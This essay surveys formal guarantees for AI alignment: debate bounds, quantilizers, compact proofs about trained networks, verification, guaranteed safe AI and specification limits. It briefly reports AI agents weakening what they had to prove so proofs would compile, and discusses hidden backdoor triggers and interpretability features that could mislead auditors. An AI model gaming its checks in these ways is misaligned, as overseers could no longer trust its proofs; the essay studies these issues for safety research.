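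- Bob may use more computing power than Alice, up to a stated limit.
- Training brings the debaters close to an equilibrium in which Bob responds as well as possible to Alice's strategy, and Alice chooses that strategy with Bob's response in mind.

For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, reversing the majority would take errors in a quarter of the positive studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000, because one wrong step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could be required to prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate only fuzzier claims. Stability was hard to define correctly. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition used conditional probabilities where it needed marginal ones, and three of the researchers later found and fixed the mistake.

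The theorem looks less reassuring with numbers in it. With ε = 0.001, it guarantees that Alice is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. If ρ is 4 and the debate lasts ten rounds, this guarantee requires that the assumptions about answerable claims and stability each fail for no more than one question in about 4 billion, and that training bring each debater within 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the best payoff available. If Alice makes nine claims per round, the formula for Bob's size gives about 2 × 10³⁰ operations for each bit of the question, not counting the formula's hidden constant, even though the complete argument would contain only 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, final claims. A trained Bob might do well with far less computation, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

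*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives a simpler protocol with a much clearer bound. Alice states which of the smaller claims are true. Bob wins immediately if he shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Otherwise he picks one claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves on to that claim. In the drug example, Bob picks one of the supporting studies, and if the majority claim is false, the chosen study is flawed at least a quarter of the time.

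If Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses a debate of d rounds with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. This bound has no hidden constant and holds for every question and every strategy Alice might use. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, the bound is about one in a million, so guaranteeing a 99% chance of catching a wrong answer would take about 4.8 million debates, each ending in a human judgement.

Li and colleagues also prove that better rules can't help much. If the best way to split up a question has this sensitivity at every step, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs about a million judgements to be right 99% of the time. The protocol still counts as asymptotically efficient, because the number of debates grows polynomially with the size of the question. The explicit formula is more useful to a designer, because it shows that fewer than 300 debates would be enough with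 three rounds instead of ten.

### A bound that holds from the first action

The main guarantee for quantilizers is a finite bound. Jessica Taylor came up with quantilizers, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced them on its blog. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

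A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as a record of what humans have done. It ranks these actions by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

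Suppose an action from the base distribution causes a catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁴, and q is 0.01. In the worst case, all the catastrophic actions rank in the top 1%. They make up 10⁻⁴/10⁻² of that 1%, so the quantilizer causes a catastrophe with probability at most 10⁻², or 1%. This bound holds even for the agent's first action, because it doesn't depend on anything converging.

The bound can still rise to 1, and so guarantee nothing, if the operators lower q to 10⁻⁴ to get better performance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this setting to a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. An agent that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

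Researchers would also have to estimate the figure of 10⁻⁴. To be 95% confident of it, they would need about 30,000 recorded actions without a catastrophe. For much rarer failures, they would face the estimation problem that ARC is working on. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

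Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, and the theorem predicted their performance badly. The guarantee applied only to a pinball game, where the quantilizers did somewhat worse than an agent that simply imitated the human players. They did best at controlling a hopping robot, a task the guarantee didn't cover. One possible reason is that a trained network only approximates a quantilizer. Carey had recordings of 380 pinball games, so a network learning from the top 1% would have only about four games.

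### Are limit theorems worth proving?

The case for limit theorems is that they show what is possible and which quantities matter. Irving and colleagues had to describe debate as a mathematical game before anyone could ask how many human judgements a debate needs. When the obfuscated arguments problem appeared, later researchers repaired the original idealized theorem, and their repairs led to the idea of stability and then to an exact count of the judgements needed.

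The 3SUM result is valuable for a similar reason. For years, theorists argued that many other problems were hard because a fast algorithm for any of them would give one for 3SUM. Alman and Vassilevska Williams have removed that evidence with their 3SUM algorithm, and the same arguments now turn it into faster algorithms for dozens of problems. They also think the exponents can be lowered further.

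Kosoy told Petillo that theorists should work in the broadest generality because nobody knows which algorithms will produce advanced AI, and because this is the right level for working out what "aligned" means. Kosoy also gave a reason not to infer too much from pessimistic bounds. Theorists can prove that in some situations one neural network cannot feasibly learn to imitate another, yet networks often learn real tasks well, presumably because the real world has some helpful structure that nobody has described mathematically. A vacuous bound is therefore not evidence that a system is unsafe.

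But a limit theorem, though a good reason to keep developing a design, is not evidence that a particular system built from it is safe. The objections to relying on limits are strong when a system is about to be deployed. The constants may be enormous, the worst behaviour may come before convergence, and one irreversible error may be enough to cause a disaster. AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware of leading AI companies, rather than for idealized agents that nobody could build. It also points out that theorems about an equilibrium apply only if training gets close enough to one.

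Negative results can carry over to real systems more easily. The agent facing two doors does badly after ten steps and after ten billion, so more training time won't help. Its designers have to change the problem, for example by letting the agent ask for help.

### What to specify in the conjecture

A theorist who gives a conjecture to an AI prover has to be especially careful about constants, because the prover can choose any value the statement allows. Suppose the conjecture is that *there is a C such that the agent's average regret is at most C/√T for every T up to a million*. If each step pays between 0 and 1, average regret can't exceed 1. The prover can then choose C = 1,000, which keeps the bound at 1 or above, and prove the conjecture in a line or two. Lean would accept the proof, even though it holds for any agent.

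The statement should therefore fix four things:

- The rate at which the bound improves, such as 1/√T, because "tends to zero" allows any delay.
- The constants, either as numbers or as explicit formulas in quantities such as S and A.
- The probability that the guarantee fails, and what that probability covers. A guarantee for 99.5% of questions is different from one that holds for every question in 99.5% of training runs.
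- The range of sizes and times, which should include the system people intend to build.

For the shutdown requests, a theorist might replace "r(T) tends to zero" with "for every T from 1 to 10⁹, the probability that the agent has ignored any of the first T requests is at most 10⁻⁶". The finite bound is far harder to prove and may well be false for most designs. A counterexample would also be informative.

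If the theorist doesn't know what constant to expect, the prover can look for the smallest one it can prove, and separately for a lower bound like Li and colleagues'. When the two are close, a large constant is due to the problem rather than a weak proof.

The theorist should also add a sanity-check lemma stating that the bound is better than the trivial one at the sizes that matter. If the bound on average regret is 1,000/√T and the trivial bound is 1, the lemma would state that 1,000/√T is below 1. This is false for every T up to a million, and the theorist could find that out before trying to prove the bound.

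## Can theorems be proved about actual trained networks?

The most direct way to get a number for a real system is to prove something about one trained network. The network is already a mathematical object, so it needs little modelling. The statement can be short too. For a network M, a distribution D of inputs and a number b, it might be

Pr[M answers correctly on an input drawn from D] ≥ b.

When a network is trained on a task with an exact right answer, every term in the theorem is easy to define, and the proof is the hard part. Such networks are therefore a test of the idea that formalizing the statement is always the bottleneck.

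### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks are transformers, the design behind modern language models, with only one layer and one attention head, a component that determines how much each item in the input counts. Each network started from different random weights, and their average accuracy after training was 99.92%.

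The obvious proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Jason Gross says in *40*, a podcast episode (Filan, 2025), that this takes about a minute. But for lists of twenty numbers, this proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ arithmetic operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3.

Gross and colleagues looked for compact proofs about particular trained networks. Checking a compact proof takes much less computation than running the network on every input. To find these proofs, they first had to work out what algorithm the weights carry out, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability.

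The algorithm is simple. The head divides its attention among the numbers in the list, and the network copies each number in proportion to its share. Larger numbers get more attention, and increasing a number by one multiplies its share, relative to the others, by about 3.4. In the list 31, 25, 25, 25, the 31 gets about 99.8% of the attention. In 31, 30, 30, 30, it gets only 53%, which leaves much less room for error.

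### Turning an explanation into a bound

Each proof combines a program, which reads a network's weights and returns a number, with an argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy, and the length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes. The programs are written in Python and the arguments are on paper, though Gross told Filan that a proof assistant could handle both.

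The explanation of the network is used only to save work. If the explanation is wrong, the number the program returns is low but still correct.

One of the proofs relies on the fact that attention takes averages, so a list with many different numbers can't be harder for the network than the hardest of some simpler lists made from the same numbers. In the list 12, 40, 7, 25, the last number has a special role because the network gives its answer at that position. Suppose the network gets every list right that ends in 25, includes 40 and contains only the numbers 40, 25 and 12. Suppose it also does so with 7 in place of 12. Then it must get the original list right.

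The program therefore only has to consider lists with at most three different numbers. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the largest, the last and a third number. For each choice, the program tries every possible number of copies of the third number and assumes the worst possible order, though order has little effect on these networks' output. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64.

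Proofs that need less computation use more of the explanation. The attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its own size and hardly at all on the last number in the list. A program can therefore group all the numbers well below the largest and check the worst effect any of them could have. If the network passes, every list the check covers counts as right; otherwise they all count as wrong, even if the network gets most of them right.

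Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table gives average results for some of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without an algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Group, and approximate two parts of the network more crudely | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

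The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. Without understanding the network, proving 95% accuracy would require running 95% of the inputs. The next reduction in computation is much less attractive, since it is a factor of 16 and lowers the bound by another 25 percentage points.

The algebraic trick doubles the bound by moving what two parts of the network have in common into one term before looking for the worst case. Taking the worst case of each part separately often allows for totals that can never happen. Suppose one part adds 10 to a score when the largest number is even, and another subtracts 10 in the same cases. Their total effect is always zero. But a program that treats them separately will combine the 0 from an odd number with the −10 from an even one, so it has to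 allow for a total of −10.

The cubic proof also works for longer lists. It proves an average accuracy of 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes. There are about 10³⁶ possible lists of twenty numbers.

### Why small errors grow

An explanation of a trained network never covers everything in the weights. The unexplained part looks like noise, and in practice most of it cancels out. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it also shows that the noise cancels.

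Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which the network calculates by multiplying four tables of weights. The product is very close to a simple pattern, whose main component is about 620 times as strong as the next. When they multiplied the tables first and then simplified the result, the error was small. Simplifying each table first took less computation, but the proof then had to allow for the worst possible combination of the four errors. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

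Deeper networks make this worse. Suppose an explanation introduces an error of at most 0.01 at each layer, and each layer can at most double any error it receives. After n layers, the bound on the error is 0.01 × (2ⁿ − 1). This bound grows from 0.01 for one layer to 10.23 for ten, even if the real error stays close to 0.01.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Gross gave Filan the example of random directions in a space with many dimensions. They are nearly always almost perpendicular, so a network can store different signals along them with little interference. Proving this for 10,000 particular directions would require checking every pair, or about 50 million pairs. Gross thinks a faster check would require either solving open problems in theoretical computer science or choosing the directions systematically instead of at random.

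### Addition and permutations

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layers, the nonlinear layers that perform much of the computation in ordinary transformers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with an MLP layer. These networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that these networks represent numbers as angles on a circle and that the MLP layer doubles an angle, but had confirmed the doubling only by trying every input.

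Yip and colleagues found out how the doubling works. The layer approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one per neuron. The error depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve is. This gives a bound that covers all inputs at once and can be computed in time proportional to the number of neurons.

In the main network, the bound on the error was 48% to 70% of the typical size of the integral, while the real error was only 3% to 5%. Any bound below 100% is evidence that the explanation captures something, but these bounds are far from a proof that the network adds correctly. They are loose because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. These errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know an efficient way to calculate by how much.

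Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Their proof compares each network with an idealized version of itself:

1. Build a network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its score for the right answer beats its score for any wrong one. The task's symmetry makes this margin the same for every pair, so one run is enough.
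3. Calculate from the weights how far the real network's scores could be from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this distance. The real network must get all of them right.

This took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. It proved that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate, but it proved nothing for about half of the networks.

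When Wu and colleagues looked inside the networks with useless bounds, they found that many of them didn't work in the way the explanation described. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% for all 100 networks. A standard experimental test, in which researchers change parts of a network and observe the effect, had not exposed that explanation's gaps. But Wu and colleagues warn that a bad bound may only come from a clumsy proof based on a good explanation.

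Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs and turned into a way of grading explanations, because proofs are so hard to get. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also treats compact proofs as a test of how accurate and simple an explanation is.

### Can machines do the work?

Until recently, people had to write a new proof for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a general method that uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few features. A proof can then treat each feature's path through the model separately, adding an error term wherever features interact.

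The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bound was meaningful within a single MLP layer, but the errors for the whole model were so large that the bound was vacuous. They reduced the interactions by penalizing them while training the crosscoder. The strongest feature at each neuron then accounted for 80% of the total instead of 30%, but the crosscoder's description of the model became about 20% less accurate. Their treatment of the attention layers is only preliminary.

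Finding compact proofs should suit AI systems well. Gross pointed out to Filan that a powerful system needs a target it can't satisfy by cheating. People can grade a proof by its length and the bound it establishes, but they will struggle to tell whether a system's English descriptions of neurons are right.

For this to be safe, a machine would also have to check the general argument. Otherwise, an AI could write a program that returns numbers that are too high. This worry is realistic, since *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that AI agents proving scientific software correct tended to weaken what they had to prove, or add unsound assumptions, if that made the proof compile. An accuracy theorem would be easier to audit than most because its statement is short.

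AI systems already prove theorems about neural networks. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) contains results that GPT-5.6 Sol derived, nearly all in one autonomous run, with proofs checked in Lean. These results concern what an architecture can compute, so they hold regardless of how well a network is trained. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks for modular addition become perfectly accurate as their width goes to infinity, but this theorem isn't about trained weights either.

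### Proofs about small regions

Conventional neural-network verification has long produced a different kind of theorem about trained weights. Typically, the theorem is that the network gives the same answer for every input in a small region around one particular input.

A common method is to pass ranges of values through the network. If x and y both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, then x − y lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and a ReLU turns this into a range from 0 to 0.2. The program repeats this for each layer. If the lowest score in the original answer's range is above the highest score in every other answer's range, the theorem holds. The ranges can be far too wide, though. If x and y are always equal, x − y is always 0, but the calculation ignores this and still gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Splitting the input region into smaller regions helps narrow the ranges.

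The field is mature enough to hold a regular competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, in which the organizers ran every tool on the same hardware and used standard file formats for networks and specifications.

A theorem about a small region guarantees nothing outside it. An accuracy bound covers every input but doesn't identify the failures. A bound of 95.3% on lists of four numbers allows mistakes on nearly 790,000 lists, while an average network actually makes about 13,400. If an attacker had hidden a trigger in the network, the lists that activate it could easily be among the mistakes in either case.

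In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply verification to parts of real language models. Researchers often interpret a model by training a simpler network to stand in for part of it and examining the simpler network's features. In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, these features show that a request is about cultivating a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the main features are about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

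To bound such mismatches, they build a region that contains the model's representations of a sentence and of its variants with synonyms. A verifier then calculates how far the stand-in could be from the model anywhere in that region. For GPT-2, the bound gets worse in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger mismatches there, so the verifier's imprecision isn't the only cause. Retraining the stand-in for layer 6 with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to survive the rewording.

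Each of these guarantees covers one layer. They combine into a theorem about the whole model only if every possible output of one layer lies inside the region verified for the next. At layer 6, the verified region was about five times too small.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that particular statements about where a model attends hold throughout a region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does the same for statements about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both this method of finding circuits and compact proofs still work only on small models.

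### What would a theorem about a language model need?

Size is the most obvious obstacle. Each extra word multiplies the number of possible inputs by the vocabulary size, so a 50,000-word vocabulary gives about 10⁴⁷ ten-word inputs, far too many to run. A proof shorter than checking every input requires understanding the model. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether interpretability will work on large models, and they don't claim that compact proofs solve this problem.

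With language, the statement stops being easy as well. The theorem about the largest number has an obvious distribution, in which every list is equally likely. Nobody has a formal distribution of everything that people might type. Theorists can substitute something exact, but each substitute has a drawback:

- A fixed collection of texts, as in the crosscoder work, gives a theorem about those texts alone. Anyone can already find out how the model does on them by running it, so the proof only saves computing time.
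- If every string of words is equally likely, nearly all of the inputs are gibberish.
- Regions built from synonyms are closer to real use, but they need a modelling assumption that the synonyms preserve the meaning. Ladner and Althoff report that GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21% of single-word substitutions. They take this as a sign that GPT-2 is fragile, though some of the synonyms may simply not have fitted the sentence.

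Accuracy may also be the wrong property to prove. Gross and colleagues' template allows any formally defined scoring function. Gross told Filan that the proofs adapt easily to a different distribution, or to a claim that no input of some kind fails, because they already divide the inputs into cases and bound the worst result in each. The bounds might become much worse. A claim that a network never fails may also be false. For example, the claim that a network always finds the largest number is false if it gets even one list wrong. For a language model, the scoring function might have to detect harm, which is much harder to define than the largest number in a list.

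### Is a proof too much to ask for?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the original work on compact proofs but doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the notion of proof is "too strict", because a proof has to account for every way parts of a network could interact, including ways irrelevant to the network's behaviour. Proving that something has no structure is also very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, although there is no reason to expect anything else.

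In its mechanistic estimates, ARC instead treats errors as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. ARC tried this approach on the networks that find the largest number. It followed roughly the same analysis as the cubic proof but approximated the errors instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

Without a proof, ARC needs another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. It proposes adding the number of bits needed to describe the explanation to the number of bits of surprise that remain. Suppose a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs gives "true" in all 256 cases. With no explanation, each case is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. One explanation is that the last gate is an OR gate, which gives "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. This takes 1 bit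 to describe and reduces the total to 1 + 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 107 bits. A better explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of the two is always true. This takes 23 bits to describe and leaves no surprise. In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC's method doesn't require one.

Gross would rather keep the proofs and change the networks. He told Filan that he was advising projects that try to fine-tune networks to remove the noise, and that he had met no fundamental obstacle to scaling up. The 90% improvement that Ladner and Althoff got from retraining is encouraging, although they retrained the stand-in, not GPT-2 itself. Developers would have to accept any loss of performance from such training.

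ARC's approach looks more practical for estimating how often a network makes ordinary mistakes, and an estimate that is usually close is more useful than a proven bound of 28%. The case for proof is stronger when a model may contain a failure that someone has hidden, or that training has produced in a form nobody is looking for. An estimate may then be wrong if the search for structure behind it missed something, but a valid lower bound still holds.

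## Which alignment questions resist formal statement?

To prove that a language model never causes serious harm, somebody would have to describe mathematically both what counts as serious harm and how the model's words affect readers. Nobody can do either yet.

| Question | What a formal statement lacks |
|---|---|
| Will this system cause serious harm? | A mathematical model of the physical and social world |
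| Are the outcomes it aims for good ones? | A function that scores outcomes as people would want |
| What goals will this training run produce? | Facts about the data, and a theory of what networks learn from data |
| Have we found every threat, and is the evidence strong enough to deploy? | A standard for when a model or a body of evidence covers enough |

Theorists may be able to supply some of these with more work. In other cases, any exact statement would replace the question with a different one.

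### Harm in the physical world

Guaranteed safe AI is a programme for making claims about harm provable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which checks that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a numerical bound.

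For instance, an AI might propose settings for a power grid, and a "gatekeeper" program would apply them only if the verifier accepted them. This requires no proof about the AI's weights, so the AI can remain a black box.

Any such guarantee depends on the world model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives 99.9%, but an ε of one in a thousand gives only 37%. The verifier can't supply ε, so people have to estimate it from evidence about the world.

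Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the world. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable AI optimizes for it.

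Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but this didn't establish that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof about the code would leave about 80% of the risk.

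Dickson expects AI's effects on people to be far harder to model than a landing. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Misinformation is harder still, because a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Even a correct proof about a DNA synthesis machine would not show its buyer that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly said the biological proposals need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

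Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model can be a sound overapproximation instead of an exact description, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. For example, a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49.

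Ammann applies this to viruses. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The claim that a virus passes this test is much easier to state than "this DNA is harmless", but it covers only viral entry. Dickson had pointed out that someone could also do harm by inserting a sequence directly into a person's cells.

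Steve Omohundro, another co-author, narrowed the claim further in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the theorem would be only that the machine can't make any others. Engineers could state this precisely today. The board's members would still have to judge, without a proof, which sequences are harmless.

Ammann also thinks the programme suits fields that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. In Ammann's view, it is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and it isn't meant to control an advanced AI's goals or guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, made the same point about failure rates to Dickson, noting that a specification can itself set an acceptable probability of harm. To deal with errors in the world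 model, Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to a cautious backup system when they diverge.

In a reply to Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and complained that its advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when arguing that it is necessary. He also thought a monitor would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That objection seems too strong, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is right, which is what the monitor checks. The complaint about scope is harder to answer. Engineers can formally state the claim "this controller keeps the grid's voltage within limits", but nobody has a formal version of "this chatbot causes no serious harm" that would keep its ordinary meaning.

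#### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has been testing these ideas since mid-2024. It has committed £59 million to a programme that Dalrymple originally directed. The first plan was to run AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

The programme has since dropped its plan to train specialized AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the specialized systems into software tools for writing and checking formal models. It later cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded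 AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

Ammann now directs the programme, which ends in late 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to its critics. Still, it has moved towards verifying software, where Dickson thought proofs were most useful. Guarantees for physical systems remain a longer-term aim. Ammann also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully.

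### Which outcomes are good?

A perfect model of the world would predict the results of an AI's actions, but someone would still have to specify which results are good. The Alignment Research Center's plan to estimate and train away bad behaviour needs what Mike Winer calls "something to align to", a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. The function would need an exact definition, but it could be far too slow to run.

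Winer notes that no short list of mathematical rules has ever captured morality well. The best current plans instead have the AI defer either to what people will decide later or to its best guess about what an idealized version of them would decide, an approach philosophers call indirect normativity. Winer prefers a modest version, in which the AI keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. But the AI could score well by influencing that future self, so a formal version would have to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good. Winer considers this a real technical problem, but ARC won't be able to test solutions for years.

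Orthogonal, an agent foundations organization, built its plan around the missing function. It wanted a goal made entirely of mathematics, because an AI's understanding of human concepts may change as it learns, and a goal written in those concepts could change with it. To pass Orthogonal's test, the goal would have to make a reasoner with unlimited computing power act desirably. Researchers would then build a real AI that pursued the goal well enough with limited computing power. Separating the two tasks would let people study the goal before anyone knew how to build the AI. But "desirably" has no formal definition, so while a prover could work out what a proposed goal implies, people would have to decide whether they wanted it.

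*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* defines an AI as aligned if a simulation of all living humans, with unlimited time and resources to study the world the AI has created, would agree that the AI is aligned. It calls this definition impossible to compute but easy to specify.

The definition is harder to formalize than it looks, because a Lean version would need a mathematical description of every living person, which again requires modelling the world. One reader also doubted that the definition was adequate, since a powerful optimizer might find a terrible world that looks wonderful to everyone who inspects it. Unlimited time to inspect it may not help, because human memory is finite and people with greatly enhanced minds might no longer share our values.

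Researchers could instead try to learn the function from what people do. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data can't identify a unique reward function, even in infinite amounts. For example, someone who buys cigarettes every week may value smoking, or may be trying to quit and failing. The purchases would be the same in either case, so observing more of them wouldn't show which explanation is right. An assistant would order more cigarettes if it accepted the first explanation and hide them if it accepted the second. To choose between the explanations, researchers have to assume something about how people's choices relate to their values.

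Combining different people's values raises another problem. Suppose three voters rank three policies as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scoring function can agree with all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites a more general result, that no method of aggregating preferences satisfies certain natural conditions of fairness and independence under realistic limits on learning. Designers can learn from such theorems which combinations of demands they can stop trying to meet, but not which values an AI should have.

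*The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts that values may have a formal representation but objects to *closed* specifications, which stay fixed while people and circumstances change. If that is right, a fixed score for every outcome leaves out part of the alignment question, because people also want to be able to change their minds for good reasons. Indirect normativity partly answers this objection, since its formula would refer to the process by which people revise their values rather than to their present conclusions. Nobody has defined that process yet, but these arguments don't prove that it can't be defined.

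In the meantime, theorists can formalize specific prohibitions. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes turning selected ethical principles into conditions that a system must never reach. As with guaranteed safe AI, a proof would cover only the modelled system, and people would have to choose the principles.

### What will training produce?

A claim about one training run, such as "this run produces a network that passes this test", can be stated exactly because the code, the data and the random numbers together determine the final weights. In general, though, the only known way to prove such a claim is to carry out the run, and developers want the answer beforehand.

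Alignment researchers would like a general law, such as "training of this kind rarely produces a model that seeks power". The theorems about power-seeking lacked such a law, which would need a definition of "training of this kind" and a theory of what networks learn. Both are missing, but there is no obvious reason theorists couldn't supply them, at least for simple kinds of training.

Some of the inputs to such a law can't be derived from theory and have to be counted. Winer's example is how often people ask a chatbot for homework help and how often for relationship advice. Winer is willing to rely on samples here, although ARC refuses to when it studies a model's weights. Training has optimized the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimized the world that way.

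Combining measurement with mathematics can reduce the number of inputs needed to estimate a failure rate. Suppose a model fails on any input whose difficulty is above 3, and difficulty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. Researchers could count the failures in a sample of inputs, or they could use the sample only to estimate the mean and then calculate how much of the curve lies above 3. If the true mean is 0, the failure rate is 0.135%, and for large samples the second method needs about 69 times fewer inputs to estimate it with the same accuracy.

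The saving comes from assuming a bell curve. If very difficult inputs are more common than a bell curve allows, the estimate will be too low however many inputs researchers collect. A theorem of this kind therefore has the form "if the inputs follow this distribution, then the failure rate is at most this much", and people applying it would need to measure whether the inputs follow that distribution.

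Deployment can also make the hypothesis false. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles in tests without needing its driver to intervene. As other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the test results may no longer apply. Theorists can allow for a stated range of changes, but people may act in ways that fall outside it. Gatekeepers avoid part of the problem because they check what an AI proposes without needing to know what goals its training produced, but they still depend on a world model that describes how people will respond.

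### Is the list complete?

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification. Their verifier can't check this requirement, because its proofs take the world model as given.

Engineers can formally conjecture that a list of failures is complete relative to a particular model, but not that they have thought of everything, because that claim loses its meaning once they specify a model. Suppose they prove that their list of ten failures includes every unsafe state in the model. They may still have left a threat out of the model. They could build a larger model and prove that a longer list is complete for that one, but the larger model could also omit a threat.

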